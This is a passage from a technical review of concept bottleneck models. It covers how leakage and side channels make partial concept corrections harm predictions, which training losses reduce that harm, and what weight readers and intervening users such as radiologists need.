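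L_int covers only the case where a user corrects every concept, while in practice a radiologist may check two or three. Verghese and colleagues study what happens in between. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, as is Christopher Banerji, a senior author of the paper by Parisini and colleagues. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as the resulting change in the average label loss, with the side channel's values held fixed:

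$$\eta(S)=R_S-R_\varnothing$$

They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. An invented example shows how correcting a concept can make the label wrong. Suppose a knee is severe exactly when it has a bone spur, half of all knees have one, and the encoder gets the spur wrong in 10% of knees, equally often in both directions. The side channel contains a flag for those knees, and the head reverses the encoder's spur value whenever the flag is on, so every label is correct. Whenever a radiologist corrects a wrong spur value, the flag stays on, so the head reverses the corrected value and the knee gets the wrong label.

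Both conditions for benign leakage hold in this example. The true spur value determines the label, so the residual can add nothing, and once the flag is known, the predicted spur value carries as much label information as the true one. The harm comes from how the head combines the representations, and the conditions only describe what the representations contain. Training with L_int would discourage this head, because its labels are wrong when all the true values are entered.

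Correcting only some of the concepts can do harm even when correcting all of them would not. Suppose a species' score is "long bill" minus "large body", and the encoder wrongly marks both as present in close-up photographs. The two mistakes cancel, so the score is 0, as it should be. Correcting only the bill changes the score to −1, and correcting the body as well brings it back to 0.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add another loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the label prediction worse:

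$$L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{j\}}-\ell_S)\big]$$

where ℓ_S is the label loss after correcting the concepts in S. Training picks the set S and the next concept j at random. This loss updates the head and the side channel but not the predicted concept values, so the encoder cannot lower the penalty by making its concepts less accurate.

They tested hybrid CBMs on the birds with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Without the two extra losses, correcting every concept raised the average label loss by 0.0198. With L_int, correcting every concept lowered it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a state that was worse than no correction. Adding L_mono reduced that share to 51.4%, and the largest harm in each order fell on average from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. Harm was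 greater when the concept set left more of the label unexplained.

The remaining harm is small on average, but η(S) averages over photographs, so a correction that helps most birds slightly and spoils the prediction for a few would count as harmless. The concept values also became less accurate. Their mean squared error rose from 0.141 without the extra losses to 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both.

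Another approach is to let the side channel respond to corrections. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the concept values and side values as draws from one joint normal distribution with learned correlations. When a user changes a concept value from ĉ to c′, the standard rule for such distributions moves a correlated side value from r to

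$$r'=r+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat c)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat c)}\,(c'-\hat c)$$

so the head no longer receives a corrected concept alongside an outdated residual. Marcou and colleagues report better predictions than competing methods on several tasks with incomplete concepts, with interventions still effective. The head's weights become harder to interpret, however. If a concept has a weight of 1, a side value has a weight of 2, and the side value moves by 0.3 for each unit of correction, the correction changes the score by 1.6 per unit instead of 1.

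### What a reader of the weights needs

For someone who reads the head's weights, leaked information inside a concept value is never benign, because it changes what the weight refers to. A side channel leaves that meaning intact if the concept values are hard and the head adds the two contributions:

$$s_y=b_y+\sum_j w_{yj}\,c_j+h_y(r)$$

The reader can interpret the sum over concepts and knows that h_y(r) is unexplained. The share of predictions that change when the side channel is switched off measures how often the unexplained part determines the label. If the head instead combines concepts and side values non-linearly, no single weight describes a concept's effect on the label.

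The weights can still mislead if the side channel contains a copy of a concept, because the head can split the influence between the concept and its copy, as it could between c and the shortcut s in Wang and colleagues' example. L_int favours the true concept value only where the copy is wrong, which may be rare on the training images. The EYE penalty discourages such copies directly, at least with a linear head.

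Removing every leak and side channel also causes a problem for someone interpreting the head's weights. Suppose y = c + u, where c and u each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. A head that receives only c gives it a weight of 1.5, because c partly stands in for the missing u. That weight correctly describes how the model uses the concept, but it overstates what the concept contributes to the label. With a side channel that supplies u, the weight falls to 1. Parisini and colleagues are right that interpreting the weights requires clean concept values, but when the concept set is incomplete, clean values do not make the weights a reliable guide to the concepts' importance.

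### What a user who only intervenes needs

A user who corrects concepts but never looks at the weights can tolerate more leakage. This user needs the label to improve, or at least not get worse, after the few corrections they are likely to make. Espinosa Zarlenga's results show that when all the concepts are corrected, a model with a large side channel can meet this standard with much higher accuracy than a leak-free model. Verghese and colleagues show that testing only with all the concepts corrected is not enough.

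Random orders also only roughly match the orders people use in practice. A radiologist tends to check the most visible or most doubtful signs first, so the developer should replay those orders on held-out cases and count how many individual labels change from right to wrong. The developer can also check whether the label changes when the user confirms a concept value that was already correct.

The test data should include cases from a different source, such as another hospital. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can severely weaken interventions when the inputs change, and intervening on the concepts does not correct unreliable values from the side channel. A model that can switch off its side channel can then fall back on the concepts, but only if its head has learned to use them.
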